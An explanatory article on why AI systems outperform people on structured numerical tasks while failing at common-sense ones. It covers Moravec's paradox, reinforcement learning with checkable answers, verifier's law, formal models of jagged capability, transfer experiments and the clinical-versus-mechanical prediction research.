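# Why AI systems beat people at narrow numerical tasks, and what this shows about their range of abilities

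## What counts as a numerical task, and what an uneven profile is

Compared with people, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do best on tasks given as numbers or formal symbols, with fixed rules and answers that a program can check. Arithmetic is the oldest example; board games, programming and mathematics came later. The same systems have often done worse than an ordinary adult on tasks that depend on everyday knowledge or on coping with an unfamiliar place.

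Two results a few months apart show how uneven AI abilities can be. In the summer of 2025, AI systems built by Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best high-school students. Later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They recommended walking. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reported both results in April 2026. Claims about what AI can or cannot do should be dated, because its abilities change quickly. Metz added that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had already gone. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, credited that year's models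 with solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics, whereas language models had struggled with basic arithmetic four years earlier.

A capability profile shows how well a system performs on each of several abilities or kinds of task. If its high and low points differ markedly from those of people, the profile is uneven or, in the word most writers now use, jagged. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the word to September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on an experiment with consultants. This frontier separates tasks AI can do from tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it can't. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024, with the example of a model that couldn't correctly say whether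 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it. "Spiky" is a looser synonym from online forums. A commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* uses it for capabilities that developed in an unusual order.

### Five properties that "numerical" runs together

"Numerical" is a poor description of what the tasks AI systems do well have in common. An Olympiad geometry problem may contain hardly any numbers, while the probability that a government will fall is a number with very little structure behind it. The word covers at least five separate properties.

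One feature of a numerical task is that its inputs are already numbers or symbols. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves. Finding and moving the actual pieces required a robot, and the robotics of the day could produce only a complicated and unreliable one. The game was the same, but the robot had to turn the board into symbols itself, whereas a person did this for the computers. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk Toner gave in October 2025, described a similar difference in office work. A code base is text that anyone can paste into a model, but a colleague's job managing grants at a university depends on several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to telephone.

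Fixed rules determine which moves a player may make and what each move leads to. Go has fixed rules, and so does Python, since the definition of a programming language specifies what any given program should do. When the rules are complete, a developer can reproduce the whole task inside a computer.

The link between inputs and outcome is stable if the facts available beforehand predict the result in the same way next year as they did last year. A link can be stable even if nobody knows the rules behind it. Nobody can write down a law that leads from a person's age and earlier convictions to a new arrest, yet a statistical association between them can persist for years. Known rules are also not enough to make an outcome predictable. A lottery has coded inputs, fixed rules, a result anyone can check and decades of past draws, but no system can predict it because the past draws have no bearing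 on the next.

An answer is checkable when a program or fixed procedure can mark it right or wrong reliably and with little effort. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, has made much of mathematics checkable. Checkable answers are useful for training as well as scoring. Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, so it needs a reliable way to decide when to give one. Toner named business strategy and event planning as work for which nobody has a good reward signal.

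Finally, tasks differ in how many examples or how much practice they offer. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing millions of games against itself, as Lee recounts. Rules and a checker make such practice easy to generate. But examples can also be plentiful without either. The web holds an enormous quantity of ordinary prose, which follows no complete set of rules and has no answer key. Language models learned to write fluently from it, which shows that AI's strengths extend beyond structured tasks.

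A structured task is one with coded inputs, fixed rules and checkable answers. The stable link and the amount of practice available determine how much a system can learn from that structure. Four tasks show that a task can have some of these properties and lack others.

| Task | Inputs already coded? | Fixed rules? | Stable link to outcome? | Checkable answer? | Examples or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
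| Playing Go | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the rules | Yes, at the end of each game | As many games as the computer can play |
| Predicting reoffending from a case file | Partly: age and record, but not interview notes | No | Weak, fairly steady | Partly: a new arrest or conviction, after a wait | Often thousands of past cases, but no way to make more |
| Predicting a one-off political event | Mostly not | Few that settle the outcome | Weak and liable to shift | Yes, once, after the date has passed | A handful of loosely similar events |
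| Tidying a stranger's kitchen | No | No | Physics is steady, the owner's wishes vary | Mostly by the owner's judgment | Slow and costly |

More can go wrong unnoticed in the reoffending row than in any other. New arrests stand in for new crimes, so a change in policing can alter the recorded answer even if people reoffend at the same rate. We also can't observe whether someone who stays in prison would have reoffended if released. Still, a statistical method can use records of past cases. The political question seems to have a clearer outcome, since a prime minister either resigns by 30 June or does not, but it lacks a set of earlier cases similar enough to count together.

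Kitchen work fails nearly every test of a narrow numerical task. Moravec wrote that before entering a kitchen, a robot would need to know the likely shapes and contents of the counters and how much force turns a tap. Thirty-five years later, International Business Times UK's *China Can Build Kung FU Robots* (2026) still named unfamiliar objects and changing surroundings as a major barrier to useful household robots. Public evidence is thin because outsiders mostly have demonstration videos to go on, and a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts (Newman, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, 2026).

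### Three kinds of system

"AI beats humans" is a claim about at least three different sorts of machine.

A fixed formula combines the facts of a case in the same way every time, for instance by adding points for each earlier conviction. Psychologists call this mechanical prediction, and it needs no computer. A formula beats people when it makes smaller errors than they do over many cases of the same kind, so the result is evidence about human judgment at least as much as about machines. People still choose which facts to record and what to predict.

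Special-purpose systems, such as a Go program or a weather model, are built and trained for one kind of task. In 2016, AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Beating a player of that rank was impressive, but the victory was narrow because it covered only one game, and AlphaGo could not have discussed the match afterwards.

General-purpose models are large language models, with or without tools, that people use for many kinds of task. When one of them beats people at one task, the same system can at least attempt others. But it is often unclear whether the model won alone or with the help of tools. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from the whole system, which may include a calculator, a search engine and a means of running code. A model that writes a short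 program to multiply two long numbers has done what a person with a laptop would do, so scoring it against someone working on paper compares a tool user with someone who has no tools. Beating people at one part of a job also does not amount to doing the job, since, as Metz observes, the pocket calculator did not replace the accountant.

### Baselines, transfer and common sense

The human baseline is the group of people an AI system is compared with, together with their measured scores. Morris and colleagues describe two main choices, a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and in their own example the choice matters a great deal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a high point on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, where it scored 13.2 out of 15 against a human average of 6.24. Students must do well in an earlier contest to sit the AIME, so this baseline is a selected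 group, and its lead over ordinary adults would be far larger. The model had a low point on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, where it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%. The next model in the line, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the same puzzles.

People are uneven too, and even the average of a large group is better at some things than at others. This is why Morris and colleagues count a model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of abilities differs from the human one, a difference they also summarize in a single "jaggedness index". The essay *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* argues that human abilities look general partly because people were the only workers available when societies divided work into jobs. If so, failing at a job shaped around human abilities does not show that a model lacks some core of generality. The point is fair, but it doesn't help someone who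 needs the job done as it now stands. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude more modestly that a single scale from less to more intelligent cannot describe a system that combines superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one domain.

Transfer is the use of what a system or person learned on one kind of task to succeed on a task that differs in some important way. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi, but it trained separately for each game, so the training method carried over and the skill at Go did not. Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that one skill can often predict similar skills in humans, but often cannot in AI. Her example is an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the fruit were a bit smaller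 than average. In 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. These problems differ only slightly from the originals, while running a shop differs greatly from doing school sums, so anyone who claims that a system's skill does or does not transfer has to specify what changed between the two tasks.

Researchers use "common sense" to mean everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that a question leaves unstated. Weeraman's question, for example, never mentions that a mechanic cannot repair a car that has stayed at home. Moravec's older example is a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it contains no model of people, diseases or bicycles. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026) still listed applying common sense among the difficulties of AI models, and argued that the type of failure matters as much as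 the number. People can plan around a colleague's mistakes because they are mostly of a familiar kind.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, made the best-known attempt to predict which tasks will be hard for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to give them even "the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving the world and moving through it. He attributed this difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that people are bad at it but didn't notice because until recently they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

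William Shanks published 707 digits of pi in 1873 after several years of hand calculation, but his result was wrong after the 527th digit. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec judged the average computer of 1991 to be roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. His estimates described an uneven capability profile decades before such profiles were called jagged.

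Moravec's paradox describes the machines of 1988 well but has problems as a law. Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) objects that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each with a measure of its difficulty for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, and so pass over the countless ones that are easy for both (measuring the brightness of a picture) or hard for both (predicting share prices). The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will show a reversal whether or not the paradox holds for tasks in general. Perception also did not stay hard for AI. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, with neural networks whose main ideas dated from the 1980s.

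Recent profiles of AI systems fit Moravec's view in some places but not others. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems. Object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, was among the weakest, which fits his view because human infants acquire it. But social cognition was among the strongest, even though animals were dealing with one another long before anyone played chess. Some results in robotics don't fit either. Figure, a robotics company, trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation, but hammering a nail is hard to train that way. Lee explains that the floor does nothing in response to the robot, while the forces between hand and hammer are hard to simulate accurately. Evolutionary age would suggest that walking is the harder task, since animals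 walked long before any of them used a hammer.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to repair Moravec's theory. The human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution cannot have written its experience of the world into the brain in the way Moravec implied, and can only have improved the brain's design and ways of learning. A skill's age alone also doesn't explain why it is hard for AI; the skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Skills of that kind vary little from person to person, and people mistake low variation for ease. Erdil's rule of thumb is therefore that AI will sooner take over tasks on which the best people far outperform the typical person, given equal training.

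In December 2024 that rule predicted early progress in the abstract parts of mathematics and in software engineering, and both did advance early. A rule based on checkable answers would have predicted the same, so these two fields don't show which explanation is right. Writing novels and senior management are a better test, because people differ enormously in their ability at both and no program can mark the results. Erdil expected both to be among the earlier candidates, though he warned of a severe shortage of data for management. In April 2026 Metz reported that reinforcement learning worked less well for creative writing than for code, and in November Lee saw no transformation of law, architecture or sales comparable to the one in programming. The evidence so far favours checkability over evolutionary history as a guide to where AI pulls ahead.

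## Theory: why structure helps machines more than people

When answers can be checked, training can reinforce an AI system's successful attempts. The trained system can then make many attempts at a new problem and keep one that passes. Fixed rules also make it possible to generate unlimited practice problems. People can use these aids too, but much less, because they work slowly and get tired.

### Learning from checkable answers

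Developers first train a general-purpose model, which is a neural network, to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model picks up some ability at arithmetic, code and much else, but this ability is unreliable. Reinforcement learning then builds on it. The model writes several attempts at a problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and scores it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

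In GRPO, a widely used version of this method, an attempt's score depends on how it compares with other attempts at the same problem. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used eight attempts per problem. If two are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. (The full algorithm also rescales these differences.) If all eight are wrong, there are no differences to learn from, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. The model doesn't need to be shown how to solve them, whereas in imitation training it learns to reproduce worked solutions written by people or by a stronger model. But because only the final answer is marked, a lucky guess after bad reasoning earns full marks.

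Marking answers can also be difficult. A model may write 0.5 where the key has 1/2, so developers often simplify expressions before comparing them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Some tasks have no final answer to compare. *UI-Mate* (2026), which covers models that operate ordinary software through its windows and menus, uses checkers that inspect the state of the computer after an attempt. Each checker must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a correctly finished example. A bad checker can meet both conditions if, for the instruction "delete the oldest invoice", it tests only whether the folder holds one file fewer. A separate stage therefore stress-tests the checkers and repairs them.

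In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, scores closely match the real quality of solutions, and scores can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

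Jason Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify. The evidence therefore includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so it can't show that difficulty rises in proportion to anything. The prediction is also hard to refute, since a defender can always call an unsolved task impossible. The law is a useful rule of thumb, but it isn't well enough established to be called a law.

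Karpathy (2025) made a similar argument in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, the best sign that a computer could take over a job was that someone could specify its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, the best sign is that the system can practise the job. This requires an environment where each attempt can start from scratch, many attempts are practical, and an automatic process rewards the good ones.

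The older criterion, whether a programmer can write out every step, is still needed to explain arithmetic. Jason Wei himself gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example where checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it. Computers beat people at this because they can follow the programmed steps without having to learn anything. Structured tasks suit both step-by-step specification, which gave machines their early lead with numbers, and checking, which underlies much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

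### Searching with a checker

A trained system can also use a checker on a new problem, by guessing repeatedly and checking each guess. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02 and n = 200, this is about 98%. Without a checker, the extra attempts barely help, because an attempt picked at random is still right only 2% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one.

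Jason Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Checking a proposed arrangement takes only simple geometry, and the size of the outer hexagon serves as a score, so the search can improve a good arrangement instead of starting again. The method doesn't have to work on any other problem. A system can therefore find a better answer than any person has, even though most of its attempts are poor.

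Search depends heavily on the quality of the checker. In the earlier example, about four of the 200 attempts are right and 196 are wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it passes four right answers and about ten wrong ones, so only about 29% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't raise that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

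| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% |

The table shows why hard problems need better checkers than easy ones. When right answers are rare, even a small rate of false acceptance can let through more wrong answers than right ones. Adding a second checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would reduce false acceptances from 5% to 0.25% and raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 29% to about 89%. Running the same checker twice would not help. False acceptances also harm training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever passed.

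The 98% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that a model has a 2% chance on every problem, or that it always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest. In the second case, 200 attempts solve no more problems than one. Real models fall between these extremes, because a model tends to repeat the same mistakes across attempts.

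Search also helps only if checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years, so proposing 200 diets would only create 200 long trials. Training also needs checks that take little work, but they needn't take less work than solving the problem. A model can therefore practise addition even though its checker simply does the sum again.

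### Practice on generated problems

When the rules are fixed, a program can both write and mark problems. It can multiply two random numbers and store the product as the answer. It can also work backwards, by multiplying out (x − 3)(x + 7) to make the problem and using the factors as the answer. It can make problems harder by using longer numbers, which keeps them at a level where the model succeeds only some of the time. In two-player games, a copy of the system can serve as the opponent.

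*REASONING GYM* (2025) provides environments for this kind of training and tests whether practice on some tasks in a domain helps with others in the same domain. Scores on the unpractised tasks rose by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra, though the tests had only 50 problems each, too few to measure the smaller gain precisely. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) applied the idea to harder mathematics by training models to find counterexamples, with a separate checking program for each theorem. Success in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, rose from 23% to 46%, although only 6.7% of the training problems came from that field.

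Generated practice is plentiful but not necessarily varied. Ten million multiplication problems will not teach a model to recognize when a situation calls for multiplication, because all of them call for it. Practice in the physical world is scarce and slow. A robot that drops a cup can't restart from the moment before. Jason Wei attributes much of the faster progress in digital work to how quickly a system can try again.

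### Human working memory, speed and fatigue

Most adults can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes 16 single-digit products, plus carries and a final addition, so nearly everyone needs paper. Paper makes up for limited memory but doesn't prevent slips. Someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will get through 1,000 dependent steps without error only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). A single slip can spoil everything after it, as it did in William Shanks's calculation of pi.

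A person's speed limits how much they can gain from a checker. At ten minutes an attempt, 200 attempts take more than 33 hours, and attention to monotonous work often declines within the first half hour. A computer can run all 200 at the same time, and fatigue doesn't make any of them worse. Machines also apply a rule the same way every time, whereas people often weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

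These limits matter less in unstructured tasks. Tidying a kitchen doesn't require a long chain of exact steps, and anyone who puts a pan in the wrong cupboard can move it. Part of the machine lead on structured tasks therefore comes from a low human baseline, and the lead shrinks when people can use calculators, checklists and colleagues. Language models also make occasional slips that compound over a long chain of steps, so a model does better to write a program for a long calculation than to work through it in words.

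### Two formal models of unevenness

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models AI's uneven abilities as a problem of patchy knowledge. He places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along this line as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers, but a small move can still change the answer enough to matter. The AI system has the exact answer at points scattered randomly along the line with average density λ. Between two neighbouring points, it makes the best possible guess by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other.

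For a task between two known points, at distances a and b from them, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length X, it equals X/6. The average gap has length 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it has average length 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ).

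Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of two metres and dangerous spans of eight. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to one metre and four. This improves the whole bridge, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. In the same way, more knowledge improves an AI system without making its performance any more even.

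That result concerns only relative unevenness. As λ grows, a user who tolerates a fixed amount of error will find fewer tasks that exceed that limit, so the model doesn't imply that surprising failures stay equally common. It also can't predict which tasks AI will do well, because it assumes the same density of knowledge everywhere. Gans mentions varying the density as a natural extension. Generated practice would then make known points dense in arithmetic and leave them sparse in household work, but the explanation would come from checkability, not from the model.

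*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) starts from the training process instead. (This is Peng Wei, not Jason Wei.) Each training step moves the network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error on the training objective. An ability improves to the extent that moving in this direction also helps it. The gain in ability i from one step is roughly −η⟨∇C_i, g⟩, where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the training error, and ∇C_i is the direction that most improves the ability. The angle brackets denote the inner product, and the minus sign is there because the step moves against g, so the gain is larger when the step points more closely along ∇C_i. An ability that the objective barely rewards gets little of the total movement, which Shu and Wei call "energy".

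The theory treats each ability as a smooth function of the parameters. It also assumes that no training step harms any ability under study, and that each unit of energy yields an improvement between fixed lower and upper limits. Because training energy is finite, using more for one ability leaves less for the others. Shared structure reduces this trade-off. If the changes that improve mathematics also improve programming, training on one helps the other. If the changes conflict, training on one harms the other, but the theory's main theorems don't cover this case because they assume no such harm.

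According to the central theorem, an uneven distribution of energy must produce uneven gains, but the proof has a gap. It establishes only a minimum gain for each ability, which doesn't determine how far apart the actual gains are. Suppose training has two steps, each using one unit of energy. In the first, ability A gets 40% of the energy and ability B gets 60%, and each unit of energy yields three units of improvement. In the second, A gets 80% and B gets 20%, and each unit yields one. A has received more energy than B, 1.2 units against 0.8, yet both abilities have improved by exactly 2. The conclusion still holds when one ability gets nearly all the energy.

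Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they predict that early concentration of energy will forecast later unevenness better than a model's size does, that larger models with the same narrow objective will stay uneven, and that adding an objective for a neglected ability will revive it. Testing these predictions requires a list of abilities, and no list is uniquely correct. A researcher who counts algebra and geometry separately may get a different measure of unevenness from one who counts them together as mathematics.

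A very small-scale experiment gives some direct evidence that networks learn what their objective requires and neglect the rest. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on an artificial game in which numbers add up in five slots, but only the total in slot 1 and the history of earlier rounds matter for predicting the next round. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10%. The networks' average prediction error was tiny, yet on specially built sequences their predicted probabilities were off by as much as 0.25. Some of these failures remained even when the networks received the exact totals as input, so incomplete knowledge of the totals was only part of the cause. Nobody has repeated the test on a large language model.

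Neither formal model includes human performance, so neither predicts where a system's profile will differ from the human one.

### Does the profile only reflect what laboratories chose to train?

In April 2026, Karpathy amended his argument about verifiability. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) attributes jaggedness to a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. Karpathy gave the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 after OpenAI added a large amount of chess data to the training text, though some people took the improvement for general progress. Taken to its limit, this view implies that nothing about rules or numbers suits machines in particular, and that they do best simply where laboratories spent their effort.

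If so, equal effort should bring equal progress whether or not a task has checkable answers. Training on one kind of task should also do little for others, since otherwise abilities that nobody chose to train would improve.

The prediction about equal effort is hard to test because laboratories put their effort where it gets results. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) describes how training on checkable answers gave so much capability per dollar that it absorbed computing power originally meant for training on text. Checkability was therefore one reason laboratories put more effort into this training, so spending records can't separate the effect of checkability from the effect of effort.

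Writing is a task where effort alone may not be enough. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ordinary AI judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent prose by models. Reinforcement learning with such a judge would teach a model to write worse, and more training would presumably make its writing worse still. Karpathy is more hopeful and thinks a council of AI judges could grade writing reasonably well.

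Researchers can also try to make a task checkable. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks such as summarizing into a game in which one player is secretly a "spy". Because the spy's identity is on record, a program can mark the other players' accusations without judging any prose. But the marks measure how well players detect the spy, which is only an indirect sign of a good summary.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the other prediction directly by comparing 18 public models with the versions from which their developers had started reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, and one model gained 30 points in its own domain but lost 23 outside it. Hu and colleagues also trained copies of one small model on mathematics, code or knowledge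 questions. Training on mathematics helped with code, but neither subject helped with a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. These results fit the training-choice view fairly well, except that mathematics and code seem to share something.

A month later, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reported broader transfer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, from 67.7 to 74.0, and its score on a programming test from 29.7 to 40.6. Imitation training on the same problems lowered the common-sense score to 66.1 or 38.2, depending on the style of the solutions it copied. So the method of training can matter as much as the subject. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* found a similar but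 smaller difference. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83% to 88%, while imitation brought no improvement.

The most informative experiment varies the problems and the marking method separately. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts. Some runs used mathematics problems and an answer checker. Others used ordinary chat requests and a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole reply without an answer key.

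| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 (harder problems) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved programming and chat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models get better only at what laboratories choose. But the results also fit poorly with verifier's law, because chat training without a checker improved mathematics nearly as much as training with one. The checker had a clear advantage only on the hardest problems. As few as 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and programming. So few prompts are unlikely to have taught the model to program, and it seems more likely that they drew out abilities it had already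 learned from text. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may carry information about correctness. The chat scores come from an AI judge, and a second judge gave much lower ones (8.9 and 21.9), though in the same order.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on visual tasks and games, and found that training sometimes taught a default strategy that was wrong elsewhere. Practice at FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, slightly lowered scores at the number puzzle 2048. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on each of four domains and tested them on the other three. They beat the original model in nine of the twelve cases. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, while training on database queries was worst for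 mathematics. *When Domains Interact* likewise found that training on other subjects disrupted mathematics and science more than puzzles and logic.

The training-choice view is wrong in its extreme form, because abilities that nobody trained also improve. A weaker version holds, because transfer is often strongest between similar tasks, and the choice of data, marking and method can reshape a model's profile of abilities within a few hours of training. The controlled runs by Hu, Huan, Yin and their colleagues used models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and the companies that build those systems don't publish what they train on.

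A decisive test would compare two equally valuable tasks that received equal money and talent, only one of which had checkable answers. Nobody has run this test. Even a complete theory of training would explain only the machine's performance. The size of its lead also depends on how well people do with the same information, which only an experiment can measure.

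## Experiments that give people and formulas the same data

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether a person or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a case. In this research a "judge" is anyone who makes a prediction, such as a doctor, a parole interviewer or a student. Psychologists call a prediction clinical when a judge combines the facts in their head, and mechanical when a formula combines them.

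*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main ground rules. The judge and the formula should have exactly the same data, and the formula's success shouldn't depend on chance features of the sample used to choose its weights. Researchers often break the first rule in the judge's favour, for example by letting the judge interview someone when the formula uses only that person's file. If the formula still predicts better, the result is convincing, but if the judge does, the extra information may be the reason.

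*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) identifies a 1928 study as the earliest known comparison. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts were favourable for each of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois, and used the count to predict whether they would succeed on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

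In 1941 a researcher named Wittman predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using a scale that added up 30 ratings. The scale put 81% of them in the correct outcome group out of five, compared with 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Some of the ratings were vague impressions of a patient's character, which evidently held useful information that the psychiatrists lost when they combined it in their heads.

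### How often formulas win

Meehl found about 20 such studies in 1954. William Grove later collected 136, containing 617 comparisons, on subjects that included medical diagnosis, success at work, parole and bankruptcy. He used the median difference within each study as its result and counted a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. The formula won 64 studies, the judge won 8, and 64 were roughly level. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

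Formulas beat experts in slightly less than half the studies, less often than the popular summary suggests. But in most studies the judge had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the judge, so some of the ties probably make the judges look better than they would have with equal information. The eight studies that judges won had no obvious feature in common. More experience or professional training made little difference.

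*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
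| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula did. For job performance, the formula's predictions accounted for about 19% of the variation in outcomes and the experts' for about 8% (the squares of their correlations), so even the formula left most of the variation unexplained. The evidence is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for weights that fit a sample too closely.

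Few of these tasks are structured. Nobody can write down the rules that make someone a good manager, and a supervisor's rating is a poor measure of whether a prediction was right. Formulas do well anyway because someone has already turned the facts into numbers, and the link between those numbers and the outcome is fairly stable.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the available facts as a lens through which a judge views an outcome. To apply his model, a researcher collects many predictions by one judge and finds the weighted sum of the facts that best reproduces them. The researcher then finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the real outcomes. Three correlations follow from this:

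- The match, G, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the facts roughly the right relative weights.
- The predictability of the outcome, R_e, is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the real outcomes.
- The judge's consistency, R_s, is the correlation between the judge's actual predictions and the weighted sum that describes them. It falls when the judge treats the same facts differently from case to case.

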